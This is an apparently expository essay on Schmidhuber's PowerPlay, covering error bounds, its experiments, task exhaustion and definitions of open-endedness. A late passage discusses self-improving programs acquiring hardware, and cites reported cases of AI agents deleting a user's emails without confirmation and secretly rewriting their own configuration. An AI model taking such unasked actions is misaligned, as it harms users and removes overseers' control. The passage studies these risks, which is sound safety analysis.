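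The other version accepts a new task without proof that the old skills survive, provided the system can show that the probability of forgetting any of them is below a constant threshold. This limits the risk in each round, but the risk accumulates over many rounds. If each round independently has a 1 percent chance of destroying an old skill, the chance of having lost none is about 37 percent after 100 rounds and below 1 percent after 500.

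The search can make this worse if the check is a statistical test. If 1,000 harmful candidates each had a 1 percent chance of passing by luck, about ten would pass, and PowerPlay keeps the first candidate that passes.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit how errors accumulate in programs that modify themselves. They give each test a smaller allowance for error than the one before, so that the allowances never add up to more than a chosen total δ. In one schedule, the k-th test gets δ/[k(k+1)]. If δ is 5 percent, the first test gets 2.5 percent and the tenth about 0.045 percent. Failed attempts also use up their allowance, so trying many candidates does not get around the limit. If each test is valid given everything that happened before it, the probability of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement is at most δ.

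Stricter tests need more evidence. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 2,400 paired trials are enough for the first test to detect an average gain of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 90 percent probability. The hundredth test needs about 5,000. In one of their simulations, with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, some of the programs skipped the stricter tests and accepted changes after a quick screening on eight examples. In 76.5 percent of those runs, the program adopted at least one change that brought no improvement.

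Their guarantee covers the average score on a chosen objective, so a change could pass and still destroy an individual skill. To protect every skill in its repertoire this way, PowerPlay would have to test each skill the change might affect and divide the allowance among those tests.

### What "no forgetting" means

Schmidhuber writes that PowerPlay "cannot forget previously learned skills", provably and by design. For Variant I, this means that after every round, the current solver passes every task in the repertoire within the limits written into that task. This follows because the system installs a solver only after demonstrating that it meets this condition.

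The claim that old skills survive depends on the demonstration. Tests must give the same result when repeated, so they must start from the same state each time. Candidates must not be able to alter the stored tasks or the checker. Wu and colleagues require something similar of their system, along with a separate argument for any change to the checker.

If the system skips some tests, the guarantee also depends on its reason for skipping them. Depending on that reason, the axioms must be true, the lists must include every affected task, or the new code must be unable to affect the frozen code, for instance through shared memory. For tasks in an unpredictable physical world, the guarantee is only that the system still reproduces the recorded actions when given the recorded inputs.

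PowerPlay doesn't protect skills outside the repertoire, which is why the two-bit solver lost 10→1. A solver that generalizes well may have many more unprotected skills than tasks in its repertoire. The guarantee also holds for a system that never accepts another task.

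## What happened when PowerPlay was built?

Srivastava, Steunebrink and colleagues (2012) presented the first experiments with PowerPlay at a conference in San Diego, in *Continually adding self-invented problems to the repertoire*. Three of the four researchers, including Schmidhuber, then extended the work in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, which describes one system that labels points in a square and another that moves an artificial eye over a photograph.

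### Labelling points in a square

The first solver is a neural network that takes the two coordinates of a point and outputs a number. It labels the point 1 if the number exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Each task is to give a particular point a particular label.

Candidate programs are strings of bits. The single bit 0 means "simplify the network", and the system does this by shrinking the weights, on the assumption that a network with smaller weights is simpler. A string that begins with 1 encodes a number N and stands for the Nth point from a pseudorandom generator. The required label for that point is always the opposite of the one the network currently gives, so the network is certain to fail before it is retrained. The system then trains the network on the new point and all earlier ones, and accepts the task if the network labels every point correctly.

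The search is a simple form of universal search that doubles the time limits with each pass. One step moves one point forwards or backwards through the network, so with 20 points a round of training takes 40 steps and a final check takes 20. A 6-bit program first gets those 60 steps in the pass where its limit is 64. In the same pass, the one-bit simplification program has a limit of 2,048 steps.

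Srivastava and colleagues estimate that simplification takes up about half of the search time. (This is right if the codes for points are self-delimiting. If every string beginning with 1 counted as a program, each length would get as much time as the single bit 0, and the share for simplification would shrink from pass to pass.)

After each accepted task, the researchers plotted the network's label across a fine grid. At the start, the border between the two labels could have any shape. The first simplifications tended to straighten it. After a few more tasks it began to bend, and it bent further as the points accumulated.

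The reason is geometric. Suppose the border is a vertical line, with 0 on the left and 1 on the right. If a new point just to the right of the line must become 0, shifting the line slightly is enough. But each accepted point leaves less room for such shifts. A new point that lies among several 1s can become a 0 only if the border bends around it.

Srivastava and colleagues call this change a new developmental stage. They say the search need not slow down as tasks get harder, because the network can reuse what it has already learned, but they report no search times. The bent border is no more accurate than the straight one, because there is no correct label for any point in the square. The system produced every label by reversing the network's current answer.

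### Moving an eye over a photograph

The second solver is a recurrent network with 20 groups of four neurons. At most one neuron in each group can be active at each step. The network is self-delimiting, meaning it ends its own run by activating a halt neuron.

The network's environment is a photograph of Lugano, seen through a movable window of 81 by 81 pixels. Srivastava and colleagues call the window a fovea, after the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. The network receives 25 numbers, each the average brightness of a patch of the window. The patches are smallest in the centre, at 3 by 3 pixels, so the network sees more detail there than at the edges. Four outputs move the window up, down, left or right, and four others set the size of the move at 3, 9, 27 or 81 pixels. If none of the direction outputs is strong enough, the window does not move.

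A task consists of constant input numbers, which identify it, and a pattern of activity that three internal neurons must show when the network halts. To find a new task, the search generates input numbers and runs the old network on them. If the network halts in time, the task is not new. If it doesn't, the search changes a few weights at random and tries again, until a modified network halts and still reproduces the stored patterns for all earlier tasks. The pattern this network halts with becomes the goal of the new task.

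This test of novelty is lenient because the old network gets a randomly chosen share of the time budget, anywhere from nothing to half. Suppose the budget is 1,000 steps and the old network gets 10 of them, but would have halted at step 20. The search could then accept a modified network that also halts at step 20, although the old one was just as good. Srivastava and colleagues don't say how often this happened.

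They label the system Variant II, the version of PowerPlay that may give up an old skill if the total cost falls. But both their programs require every earlier task to stay solved. The second allows trade-offs only in speed, so a simplification may slow down one task if the others speed up enough to compensate.

### What the system learned in eight hours

In the run the paper describes, the system accepted 340 tasks within 8 hours on a standard PC. Of these, 67 were new action sequences of up to 27 steps, and the other 273 were simplifications.

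A simplification could reduce either the sum of the squared weights or the number of times the network used its connections across all tasks, without increasing the other. A reduction in the sum had to be at least 0.1 percent. If all 273 simplifications had reduced the sum by this minimum, they would together have removed only about 24 percent of it.

As the run went on, the network used fewer connections on its first five tasks, though the number occasionally rose. It also tended to produce outputs on fewer steps. Srivastava and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network was building internal representations of its interactions with the photograph. A simpler explanation is that the goal of each task is only a pattern in three internal neurons, so the network can drop any eye movement it doesn't need to reach that pattern. An action sequence can therefore change or shrink while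 the skill still counts as remembered.

A typical task used about 600 of the network's 1,120 connections, but adding a new skill changed only 2.9 weights on average. The search chose at random how many weights to change, from 1 to 15, so the average would have been about 8 if large changes had succeeded as often as small ones. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the low average to PowerPlay's bias towards tasks that it can check quickly. But changing many weights at random is also more likely to break an old skill, which would favour small changes even if checking took no time. The experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

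They also conclude that each new task reuses a lot of knowledge, since nearly all the connection weights it relies on stay the same. Some of those weights may be left over from the untrained starting network.

The figures also suggest a limit on how much time component tracking can save. If each task uses 600 of 1,120 connections, the average connection serves more than half of all tasks. Changing three random connections would then affect about 90 percent of the repertoire, assuming their uses are independent. Tracking therefore avoids much retesting only if the successful changes fall on rarely used connections. Srivastava and colleagues report that the sets of connections used by different tasks came to overlap less, but not how many tests the system skipped.

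### What the experiments did not measure

The paper doesn't report the times between accepted tasks, which would be the best evidence on whether the system was slowing down. We can calculate only an average of about 7 minutes per new action sequence. That average fits both a steady pace and a run in which each sequence took 5 percent longer to find than the one before. In such a run, the first sequence would have taken about 1 minute and the 67th about 24 minutes, and the 134th would take more than 10 hours.

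According to one figure in the paper, 50 of the first 227 accepted tasks (22 percent) were new action sequences, compared with 17 of the remaining 113 (15 percent). New skills may have become harder to find relative to simplifications, but a difference of this size could easily be chance.

There is also no baseline. Srivastava and colleagues could, for example, have run the same network without simplification, or with tasks picked at random instead of by how much computation it takes to find and check them. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether 67 sequences in 8 hours is a lot, or which parts of PowerPlay were responsible for them. All the plots of the second experiment come from one run. Srivastava and colleagues state that the results were consistent over many runs, but don't say how many runs there were or how much the results varied.

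The system also never attempted a problem set by a person, as Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge. They hypothesize that a system that has run PowerPlay for a while will solve many users' problems faster than one that hasn't, but they leave this for future work. A fair test would have to count the time spent on self-made tasks. If eight hours of play reduced the time per problem from two hours to one, the system would need to solve eight problems to make up the time spent playing.

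### Giving PowerPlay somebody else's problem

Schmidhuber proposes two ways to do this in the PowerPlay paper. One is to let a user set the task for a given round. PowerPlay then searches only for a change that lets the solver do this task without losing its old skills. The code for the task stays in the solver and makes some later self-made tasks easier to find than others. He thinks users could push the system in a useful direction by regularly inserting suitable goals.

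But in such a round PowerPlay cannot pick an easy task. If the user's task is too hard, the search may never finish, and PowerPlay cannot add self-made tasks to its repertoire in the meantime unless the designer sets a time limit. Even a solvable task may take a long time, because the search must reject every solution that breaks an old skill.

The other way avoids this last problem. The user copies the current solver and searches for a solution starting from the copy, which is free to forget everything else. Schmidhuber expects this to be much faster than starting from scratch if the self-made skills contain code needed to solve the new problem.

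Schmidhuber concedes that self-made skills may slow the search down rather than speed it up. In universal search, giving more time to programs that call stored skills leaves less for all the others. If the share of time for programs that call stored skills rises from 50 percent to 90, the share for the others falls from 50 percent to 10, so a problem that needs one of the others takes five times as long to solve.

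The fovea network might well have gained little from its practice. Suppose a user wanted it to halt whenever a church tower was in the centre of the window. Having learned to move the window and halt might help, but none of its 67 skills had to depend on what the photograph showed, because a task required only that the network halt with the right internal pattern.

Schmidhuber says the benefits of curious exploration seem obvious in the real world, and he points to earlier experiments with simpler curious agents. However, in the journal version of the PowerPlay paper, published in 2013 after the two experiments, he repeats the concession and still asks when the tasks an agent invents help it solve tasks set from outside.

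### One Big Net For Everything

The 2018 paper on combining skills in one network deals mostly with tasks that users supply. To learn a new task, Schmidhuber makes two copies of the network, one with its earlier training and one from before any training. Both copies get equal time to learn the task by trial and error, stopping when one succeeds or time runs out. He describes the untrained copy as a safety belt in case earlier learning has made the other too biased.

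As with the equal split of search time in OOPS, useless skills can then at most double the time a fresh start would need. But a task on which experience helps also takes twice as long as it would with the experienced copy alone.

Training the main network on recordings of the successful copy can also save trials. Schmidhuber gives the example of a robot in a maze that has to obey spoken commands. Learning to understand speech by trial and error would take far too long. Instead, one copy can learn to always go to the north-east corner, ignoring what it hears, and a later copy can learn to do the same for the north-west corner. The recordings include the commands as well as the movements, so the main network can learn from them which command goes with which corner, without further trials.

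He also suggests a simple way to order a list of tasks. The system spends a fixed time on each one and skips those it can't solve. After each pass through the list, it tries the remaining tasks again with whatever it has learned. If it solves nothing in a pass, it doubles the time per task. This prevents one hard problem from blocking the rest. However, the list is fixed, and the procedure stops once every task is solved. For a system that also invents tasks, he refers back to PowerPlay.

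The paper reports no experiments. Schmidhuber supports the proposal with an argument about description length. A network that has learned to predict videos of people putting toys into boxes probably contains information about how hands and elbows move. If that information makes the program for a robot doing the same job much shorter, a search that can use the network will find the program much sooner. The argument holds whenever old knowledge shortens the new program enough, but it doesn't establish how often that happens. Schmidhuber also admits that a limited period of retraining won't preserve old skills perfectly, though he expects repeated retraining to improve performance on all tasks over time.

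A brief search found no later implementations or independent replications of PowerPlay, though it may have missed some. This does not count newer systems in which language models write problems.

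## Does PowerPlay ever run out of problems?

PowerPlay can finish a round only if a valid pair of new task and modified solver exists. Srivastava and colleagues write that the process of discovering and solving a new task "can be repeated forever", without stating any conditions. The PowerPlay papers contain no theorem on whether PowerPlay ever runs out of problems, but their rules are precise enough for us to work out the answer in several cases.

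### A finite number of solvers

Suppose there are N possible solvers, and each always gets the same result when it repeats a task. Under Variant I, a replaced solver can never return, because it failed the task the system accepted when replacing it, and every later solver must pass that task. All the solvers in the sequence, including the first, are therefore different. Each accepted task adds one solver, so the system can accept at most N − 1 tasks.

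PowerPlay may accept far fewer tasks. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to N, and solver k answers 1 to input k and 0 to every other input. The system starts with solver 1. If it first accepts "answer 0 to input 1", it rules out only solver 1 and can switch to solver 2. Continuing this way, it can accept all N − 1 tasks. But if it first accepts "answer 1 to input N", only solver N passes, so the system has no other solver to switch to and runs out of problems after one round. PowerPlay doesn't check for such dead ends, because it accepts the first pair it can validate.

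On real hardware N is finite but enormous. If each weight takes 32 bits, a network with 1,120 connections, like the one that moved the artificial eye, has 2^35,840 possible settings, a number with almost 11,000 digits. The limit on the kind of task can matter much sooner, as in the two-bit run, which stopped after 4 tasks although 16 functions were available.

When no valid pair is left, the search never halts and keeps doubling its time limit and rejecting candidates. An observer can't easily tell it from a search that will succeed later.

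The counting argument also depends on repeatable tests. In a noisy world, a solver might fail a task through bad luck, and an identical copy might then pass it. A system that judged novelty by single trials could therefore keep accepting tasks forever, even if the solver never changed.

### Limits that bind every later solver

Under Variant I, a task's size limit also applies to every later solver. If we take Schmidhuber's general form of a task literally, even the first task has such a limit, n. There are 2^n − 1 strings shorter than n bits, counting the empty one. So the system can accept at most 2^n − 1 tasks, even on a computer with unlimited memory.

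That is 1,023 tasks with n = 10 and about 3 × 10^150 with n = 500, where the limit has no practical effect. In the OOPS paper, Schmidhuber quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite".

He probably didn't intend the first task to cap all future growth, because he also discusses solvers with potentially unlimited storage.

A tight time limit can end the process too. Suppose reading a bit takes one step and printing an answer takes another. If PowerPlay's first task is "answer 1 to input 11 within 1 step", the solver has no time to read anything, so it must print 1 whatever the input is. After accepting this task, the system can never learn to answer 0 to any input.

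### Unlimited storage

Now suppose the tasks have no size limits, memory is unlimited, and every task allows enough time to look up an answer in a table. Each task requires a particular output, and there are infinitely many inputs. Then a valid pair always exists.

A candidate can construct a new task by picking an input that no task in the repertoire uses, running the old solver on it for the permitted time, and making a different answer the correct one. It then builds a solver containing a table of the new answer and all the answers in the repertoire. The old solver fails the new task, but the new solver passes it and all the earlier ones. Often the candidate could instead keep the old solver and store the new answer as a single exception, provided the extra check doesn't push an old task over its time limit.

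The table doesn't have to get slower as it grows. It can be stored as a tree that branches on each bit of the input. On an idealized computer that can jump to any memory address in one step, looking up an answer then takes time proportional to the length of the input, however many entries the table has.

Universal search finds a valid pair in every round. The candidate described above has a finite length and finishes in a finite number of steps, so it gets a positive share of the search time and eventually succeeds, unless another candidate succeeds first. Under these conditions, Variant I keeps accepting tasks forever.

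But a growing lookup table satisfies every condition in this argument, so the rules of Variant I can't guarantee anything better than a table. PowerPlay wouldn't necessarily build one, since the search may find something better first.

### How Variant II can alternate between two solvers

Variant II accepts any change that lowers the total cost by more than a threshold ε, so it can return to an earlier solver. It can run forever with only two solvers, one that always prints 0 and one that always prints 1.

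Suppose both solvers have the same length and ignore their input. A failed task adds 10 to a solver's penalty and a solved task adds 3, except that the first task requiring a 0 adds only 2 when solved, for example because its test doesn't require the solver to halt afterwards. The threshold ε is 0.5. The system starts with the solver that prints 0, and the new tasks alternately require a 1 and a 0, each for an unused input. The table leaves out the solvers' lengths because they cancel.

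| Round | New task requires | New solver prints | Cost of old solver | Cost of new solver | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 35 | 29 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 39 | 38 | 1 |

In round 2, for example, the old solver uses 3 units on the first task and 10 on the second. The new one uses 10 and 2, which saves 1. The savings alternate between 6 and 1 forever, and each exceeds the threshold. After 1,000 rounds the list contains 1,000 tasks, whereas Variant I would have stopped after one. The solver passes 500 of the 1,000 tasks by always printing 0, as it did at the start.

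(Schmidhuber wants solved tasks to have negative costs. Subtracting 6 from every cost in the example achieves this and leaves the savings unchanged.)

The example depends on one task being easier to solve. If every task took the same effort, giving up one old task to gain a new one would save nothing, so Variant II would never forget a task, at least while all solvers had the same length. In the example, the extra saving of 1 decides the comparison whenever the two solvers have equally many tasks in their favour.

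A threshold of 3.5 or more would stop the endless alternation, because each later task changes the difference between the two solvers' costs by 7, and switching back requires a change of more than twice the threshold. But a high threshold also blocks small, real improvements.

The cycle also needs an endless supply of tasks. If both the tasks and the solvers were finite in number, the list would eventually be complete. Every further round would then have to lower the cost of the same list by more than ε, which can't continue forever.

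### Does PowerPlay outgrow trivial tasks?

PowerPlay might go on inventing trivial tasks, each solved by a separate part of the solver. Schmidhuber replies that the system will have to share code between tasks once its storage is full. He adds that it will often do so before that point, and even if storage is unlimited, because reusing code takes little computation.

The first part of the reply assumes that the stored solutions can be compressed. Suppose the repertoire consists of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, each chosen by a coin flip, to a fixed list of inputs. The solver almost certainly could not compress them. Variant I would then be stuck, because it would have no room for new answers and could not give up old ones.

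Unlike coin flips, however, PowerPlay's answers can all be recreated by rerunning the original program, if the search is deterministic and receives no outside data. A description of the repertoire after a million rounds therefore needs only that program, about 20 bits to specify the number of rounds, and a small overhead. But a solver that used this description would have to repeat the search to answer a question, and would almost certainly miss its time limits. In practice, the answers could be as hard to compress as the output of a pseudorandom generator. A storage limit leads to useful compression only if the tasks share a pattern that the solver can exploit quickly.

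The second part of the reply, that reuse takes little computation, faces a problem that Schmidhuber discusses in the OOPS paper. Most possible pairs of programs have no information in common, so knowing one doesn't help in finding the other. He answers that real problems are not random pairs, since teachers set series of related exercises and people find problems interesting when they relate to what they already know. PowerPlay has no teacher unless a user inserts tasks, but its search favours programs that are short given the stored code, which should make new tasks resemble old ones.

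But resemblance to old tasks doesn't help if the old tasks were trivial. Suppose a 30-bit candidate picks the first unused input, requires a different answer for it and stores that answer as an exception. The same candidate works again in the next round. If a later program can call the stored copy with 12 bits, it gets about 262,000 (2^18) times the share of search time it would get by writing the candidate out. Reuse then makes the next trivial task faster to find, and a more interesting task has to compete with it.

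We can't tell from the experiments which tendency is stronger. Each task typically used 600 of the fovea network's 1,120 connections, so the skills had to share connections from the beginning. Keeping all 67 skills separate would have taken about 40,000 connections. Testing Schmidhuber's reply would require a solver with plenty of unused storage, to see whether the search still tended to share code.

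Variant II offers another defence against lookup tables because its cost includes the solver's length. The earlier settings were a maximum time of 100 steps, a reward of 150 and a threshold of 5. With these settings and an α of 1, solving a new task in 40 steps lowers the cost by 210. A 60-bit table entry adds 60, so the net reduction is 150, which is above the threshold, and Variant II accepts the entry. If α is 0.2, solving the task lowers the cost by only 42, which is less than the 60 the entry adds, so Variant II rejects it. The designer can therefore discourage lookup tables by choosing a small α, but the system may then also reject useful skills that take a lot of code.

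An agent can't measure its learning progress on infinitely many tasks, so *OMNI* (2023) uses foundation models (large models trained on broad data) to propose tasks that people would find interestingly different. The prompt lists tasks the agent already does well and tasks it has tried without success. The model also writes the code that checks whether the agent has completed the new task. In a simulated kitchen, an agent trained this way learned more tasks than agents whose tasks were sampled uniformly or chosen using a measure of learning progress.

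This makes trivial variations less likely, but the standard for what is interesting no longer comes from the agent's own search, and it is only as good as the model's estimate of what people find interesting.

### How long until the next task?

Even if PowerPlay never runs out of problems, it may take longer and longer to find them. Schmidhuber expects new tasks to become "more and more difficult" to invent without forgetting old solutions. But in the 2012 paper on the experiments, Srivastava and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, write that the search time for harder tasks "need not grow over time".

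The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since one describes what he expects and the other what is possible. Later in the same paper, the claim is only that search time need not grow in proportion to the number of earlier tasks. It could still grow, for example, with the square root of that number.

The bound for OOPS shows what the waiting time depends on. If a valid candidate p takes k steps, including all checks, and has probability P(p), Schmidhuber calculates that the search needs at most about

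8k / P(p)

steps. Tracking which connections serve which tasks can limit k, but it doesn't prevent P(p) from shrinking when valid candidates become longer.

If k is 1,000 and the computer carries out a billion steps per second, finding a 30-bit candidate takes at most about 2.4 hours, and finding a 60-bit candidate takes at most about 290,000 years. Nobody knows in advance how many bits the next valid candidate will have, so we can't use the formula to predict the wait. Schmidhuber gives no other bound on the time between tasks.

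We can bound the waiting time for the lookup table. If the probabilities of programs stay fixed, the candidate that builds the table and adds an entry has the same probability in every round. The wait is then at most a fixed, though possibly enormous, multiple of the time needed to write and check the table. But the new tasks in this case may be worthless, and no such bound is known for tasks that require a new general method.

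The ban on forgetting is one reason to expect a slowdown. Suppose a random change to a network has a 98 percent chance of leaving each old skill intact, independently of the others. With 67 skills, about 26 percent of changes preserve them all. With 340 skills, only about one in a thousand does, and with 1,000 skills, fewer than two in a billion do. Faster testing would reduce the time spent on each failed candidate, but not the number of failed candidates.

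If each change affected only three skills, about 94 percent of changes would preserve all existing skills, however many there were. So a solver made of separate modules might avoid this slowdown. The search would still have to find changes that solve something new, and we can't tell how these effects combined without search times from the 2012 experiments.

A process that never ends in theory can also become so slow that it stops in practice. If the first task takes one second to find and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, every task still takes a finite time to find, but the first 40 together take about 35,000 years.

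### Programs that acquire hardware

A computer with fixed memory can hold only finitely many different solvers, so Variant I can continue forever only if its memory keeps growing. In principle, the memory could grow very slowly. Since no solver can appear twice, a million rounds require more than a million different solvers, at least one of which must be 19 bits or longer. Real systems will probably need far more than this minimum. For example, a table of a million arbitrary yes-or-no answers needs about a million bits for the answers alone.

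Schmidhuber allows for candidate programs that acquire processors and storage while they run. In that case, he would define a time step as a fixed interval on a reliable physical clock, instead of a fixed number of instructions.

Under this definition, new hardware can directly produce new tasks. Suppose the solver takes two seconds to do an old task on one processor, and a candidate acquires a second processor, splits the work and finishes in one second. "Do the old task within 1.5 seconds" is then a valid new task, because the old solver fails it and the new one passes. Once this task is in the repertoire, Variant I rejects any later solver that gives up the second processor, unless it makes up the lost speed some other way. PowerPlay can behave like this without a goal of acquiring hardware, as long as acquiring a processor is the easiest way to produce the next valid task.

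Rejected candidates could also cause harm. The search can undo their changes in memory, but not their effects on other computers or physical devices. Schmidhuber acknowledges in the OOPS paper that the method loses its theoretical foundation in environments that cannot be reset. An uncontrolled system might try millions of programs for every one it accepts, and any of them could have lasting effects.

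These possibilities give some substance to Schmidhuber's warning against releasing a general version of PowerPlay onto a computer network. He compares such a system's drive for greater problem-solving capacity to the way many people seek power once they have met their basic needs, and adds that unchecked curiosity may be fatal to the learning system. The warning applies to a version with general tasks, solvers and search, and with access to resources outside its own computer. The neural network in the 2012 experiment, by contrast, could only move a window over a photograph.

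Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study the risks of open-ended AI before anyone deploys it widely. They focus mainly on agents based on language models. They think such systems are inherently unpredictable because a system that keeps producing novel results must eventually produce some that an observer could not have foreseen. A safety assessment may therefore become outdated as the system changes. The same is true of PowerPlay, where a test of solver 100 provides little evidence about solver 101 unless the test is itself a task in the repertoire.

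Adding safety tests as tasks would help somewhat, because under Variant I every later solver would have to pass them. But each test covers only a particular situation, and the solver could still behave dangerously in others. The tests also wouldn't constrain what rejected candidates do during the search.

Sheth and colleagues give two examples of agents that departed from their original instructions. One, built with the agent software OpenClaw, began deleting a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask for confirmation. Another scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and the user noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Neither agent was fully open-ended, and Sheth and colleagues present the cases as early signs of the problem. They are weak evidence of how often an open-ended system would lose or rewrite its instructions.

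Sheth and colleagues' concern about resources in the position paper differs from Schmidhuber's. They worry that open-ended systems may use a lot of computing power before producing anything useful, if they ever do. They cite FunSearch, which writes programs with the help of a language model and needed about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing items into bins. In their section on resources, they treat this computing use as waste and do not discuss a system that acquires its own hardware.

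Sheth and colleagues recommend sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running programs, and limits on actions in the real world. A working sandbox would prevent both accepted and rejected candidates from taking over other machines. It would also fix the memory available to PowerPlay, so the limit of N − 1 tasks would apply again. Sheth and colleagues also suggest budgets for the complexity of what a system produces. In PowerPlay, limiting how much the solver may change in one round would slow its growth. But limiting the solver's total size would eventually end the supply of new tasks under Variant I.

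## What would count as unbounded growth?

Under the right conditions, PowerPlay's Variant I can accept tasks forever, even if its solver is only a growing lookup table. Several researchers have proposed definitions of open-endedness meant to set a higher standard. We can compare these definitions by applying each to two imaginary solvers.

Each round, the **table solver** adds one line that pairs the next unused input with an answer chosen by a coin flip. The **arithmetic solver** learns addition, then multiplication as repeated addition, then powers as repeated multiplication, and so on. It deletes any stored answers that a new rule makes unnecessary. Both solvers have unlimited memory, and every task allows enough time for the solver's method. Most people would say that only the arithmetic solver becomes more capable.

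### New to whom?

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) treats novelty as the core of open-endedness. It defines a process as open-ended for an observer if, after any given time, the process will still generate something new to that observer, whether a goal, a skill, a policy or anything else. Such a process must generate infinitely many different items, because another new one always follows.

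Sigaud and colleagues point out that this definition is easy to meet. An agent meets it by setting itself the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and so on. A vehicle also meets it if its successive goals are half its top speed, then three quarters, then seven eighths, and so on, even though its improvements shrink towards zero.

Both solvers pass if the observer counts every new task. A more demanding observer may regard all lines of the table as the same kind of task, in which case the table solver fails. But this observer may also lose interest in the arithmetic solver, which takes the same step every time. Sigaud and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion, under which the process must also keep generating new kinds of goals, though they acknowledge that these could be trivial too.

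Whether PowerPlay's growth is unbounded depends on whether we count tasks or solvers. In the earlier example where Variant II alternates between two solvers, every task is new, but the solvers repeat. Variant I grows without bound by either measure if it has unlimited memory and no limits on the solver's size, since it never returns to an earlier solver. On a computer with fixed memory, neither variant can continue forever, so neither grows without bound.

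### Surprising but learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make the observer's judgement more precise. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as research papers or successive versions of a program. An observer studies the first t artifacts and uses them to predict a later one, number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error of this prediction, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is novel if

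for all t and all T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In other words, if the observer stops studying at any point, harder artifacts are always still to come. The system is learnable if

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that studying more artifacts always improves the prediction. A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer. Sheth and colleagues use the same definition in their paper on safety.

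TV static fails the novelty condition. Once the observer has learned that every pattern of pixels is equally likely, no later picture is harder to predict than any other. A TV that keeps switching to unrelated random channels isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

The result also depends on who is observing and for how long. A mouse can't learn from a series of aircraft designs, and a superintelligent alien might not find them surprising, but an engineering student may find them both novel and learnable. AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period.

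They also offer a version of the definition that uses the number of bits the observer needs to encode an artifact instead of the prediction error. Testing the two solvers with this version gives an awkward result.

If the artifacts are single lines of the table, each answer takes one bit to encode, however many lines the observer has already seen, so the table solver is neither novel nor learnable. But Hughes and colleagues treat each successive version of AlphaGo's whole policy as an artifact (AlphaGo is a program that mastered Go partly by playing against itself), and we can do the same with the solver. An observer who has seen the table after 40 rounds needs 60 bits to encode the table after 100 rounds, one for each unknown answer, and 160 bits for the table after 200 rounds, so later tables are harder to predict. An observer who has seen 50 rounds needs only 50 bits for the table after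 100, so seeing more rounds helps. In general, an observer who has seen t rounds needs T − t bits to encode the table after T rounds. Both inequalities therefore hold however long the table grows, and a growing list of coin flips is open-ended by this definition.

The arithmetic solver is open-ended for an observer who has to learn each operation separately. But an observer who notices that each operation consists of repeating the one before can predict all the later ones, so they are no longer novel. This observer would call only the table solver open-ended.

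PowerPlay's sequence of solvers could also pass if the observer can't predict what its search will find. But the table solver passes too, so passing would not show that PowerPlay's abilities were improving.

### How much information does a reward require?

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without learning anything that improves its performance. The growing list of coin flips is an extreme case. Their definition starts from the reward an agent can earn and measures how much the agent has to know to earn it.

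They work with bandit problems, which are named after slot machines. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on the action, chance and an unknown parameter θ. This parameter stands for everything the agent doesn't know about the environment at the start. An action affects later steps only through what the agent learns from it.

The **bit-equivalent** of an expected reward ρ is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach it:

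B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the parameter and the action, which measures how closely the choice of action depends on the facts. (Strictly, B(ρ) is the greatest lower bound of these values. Zhu and Van Roy measure it in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits.)

Suppose one of two machines pays 1 and the other pays 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. An agent that picks at random needs no information and receives 0.5 on average. To be certain of receiving 1, it needs one bit of information to identify the good machine. Picking the right machine 75 percent of the time takes only about 0.19 bits. No reward in this environment requires more than one bit, so the agent soon has nothing useful left to learn.

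Zhu and Van Roy judge an agent by converting its expected reward at each step into its bit-equivalent and averaging the results over the first T steps. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T, and they say that such an agent achieves open-ended learning.

Reward size alone would be a poor measure. Suppose action number n always pays n dollars and the agent knows this. It can then earn as much as it likes without learning anything, so the bit-equivalent of every reward is zero.

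### Why ordinary bandits fail

With N machines, it takes at most log₂ N bits to name one, so no reward can require more information than that. For 1,024 machines, the limit is 10 bits. The agent only needs to know which machine to choose, but it may learn far more about the environment. For example, if a machine always gives the same reward, which could be any real number between 0 and 1, a single try reveals infinitely many digits.

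Other environments fail because information arrives too slowly. The bit-equivalent of an agent's reward can't exceed the information the agent has gained, because it can't act on facts it doesn't have. If the reward depends linearly on d unknown numbers, with Gaussian noise and actions of limited size, the information gained by step T grows only in proportion to d log T. Zhu and Van Roy also rule out the usual kinds of Gaussian process bandit, in which the agent searches a smooth random landscape for high points.

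Having infinitely many machines doesn't help if their average payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution. After T steps, the agent has tried at most T of them, and naming the best of those takes at most log₂ T bits, or about 20 bits after a million steps.

That figure and the reward can both grow without limit. If the machines' average payoffs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best of a million machines pays about 4.9 on average, and the best of a trillion about 7.1. So an agent may still improve forever in an environment that fails the definition. The environment fails because the information behind the improvement grows more slowly than the definition requires.

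### The insatiable bandit

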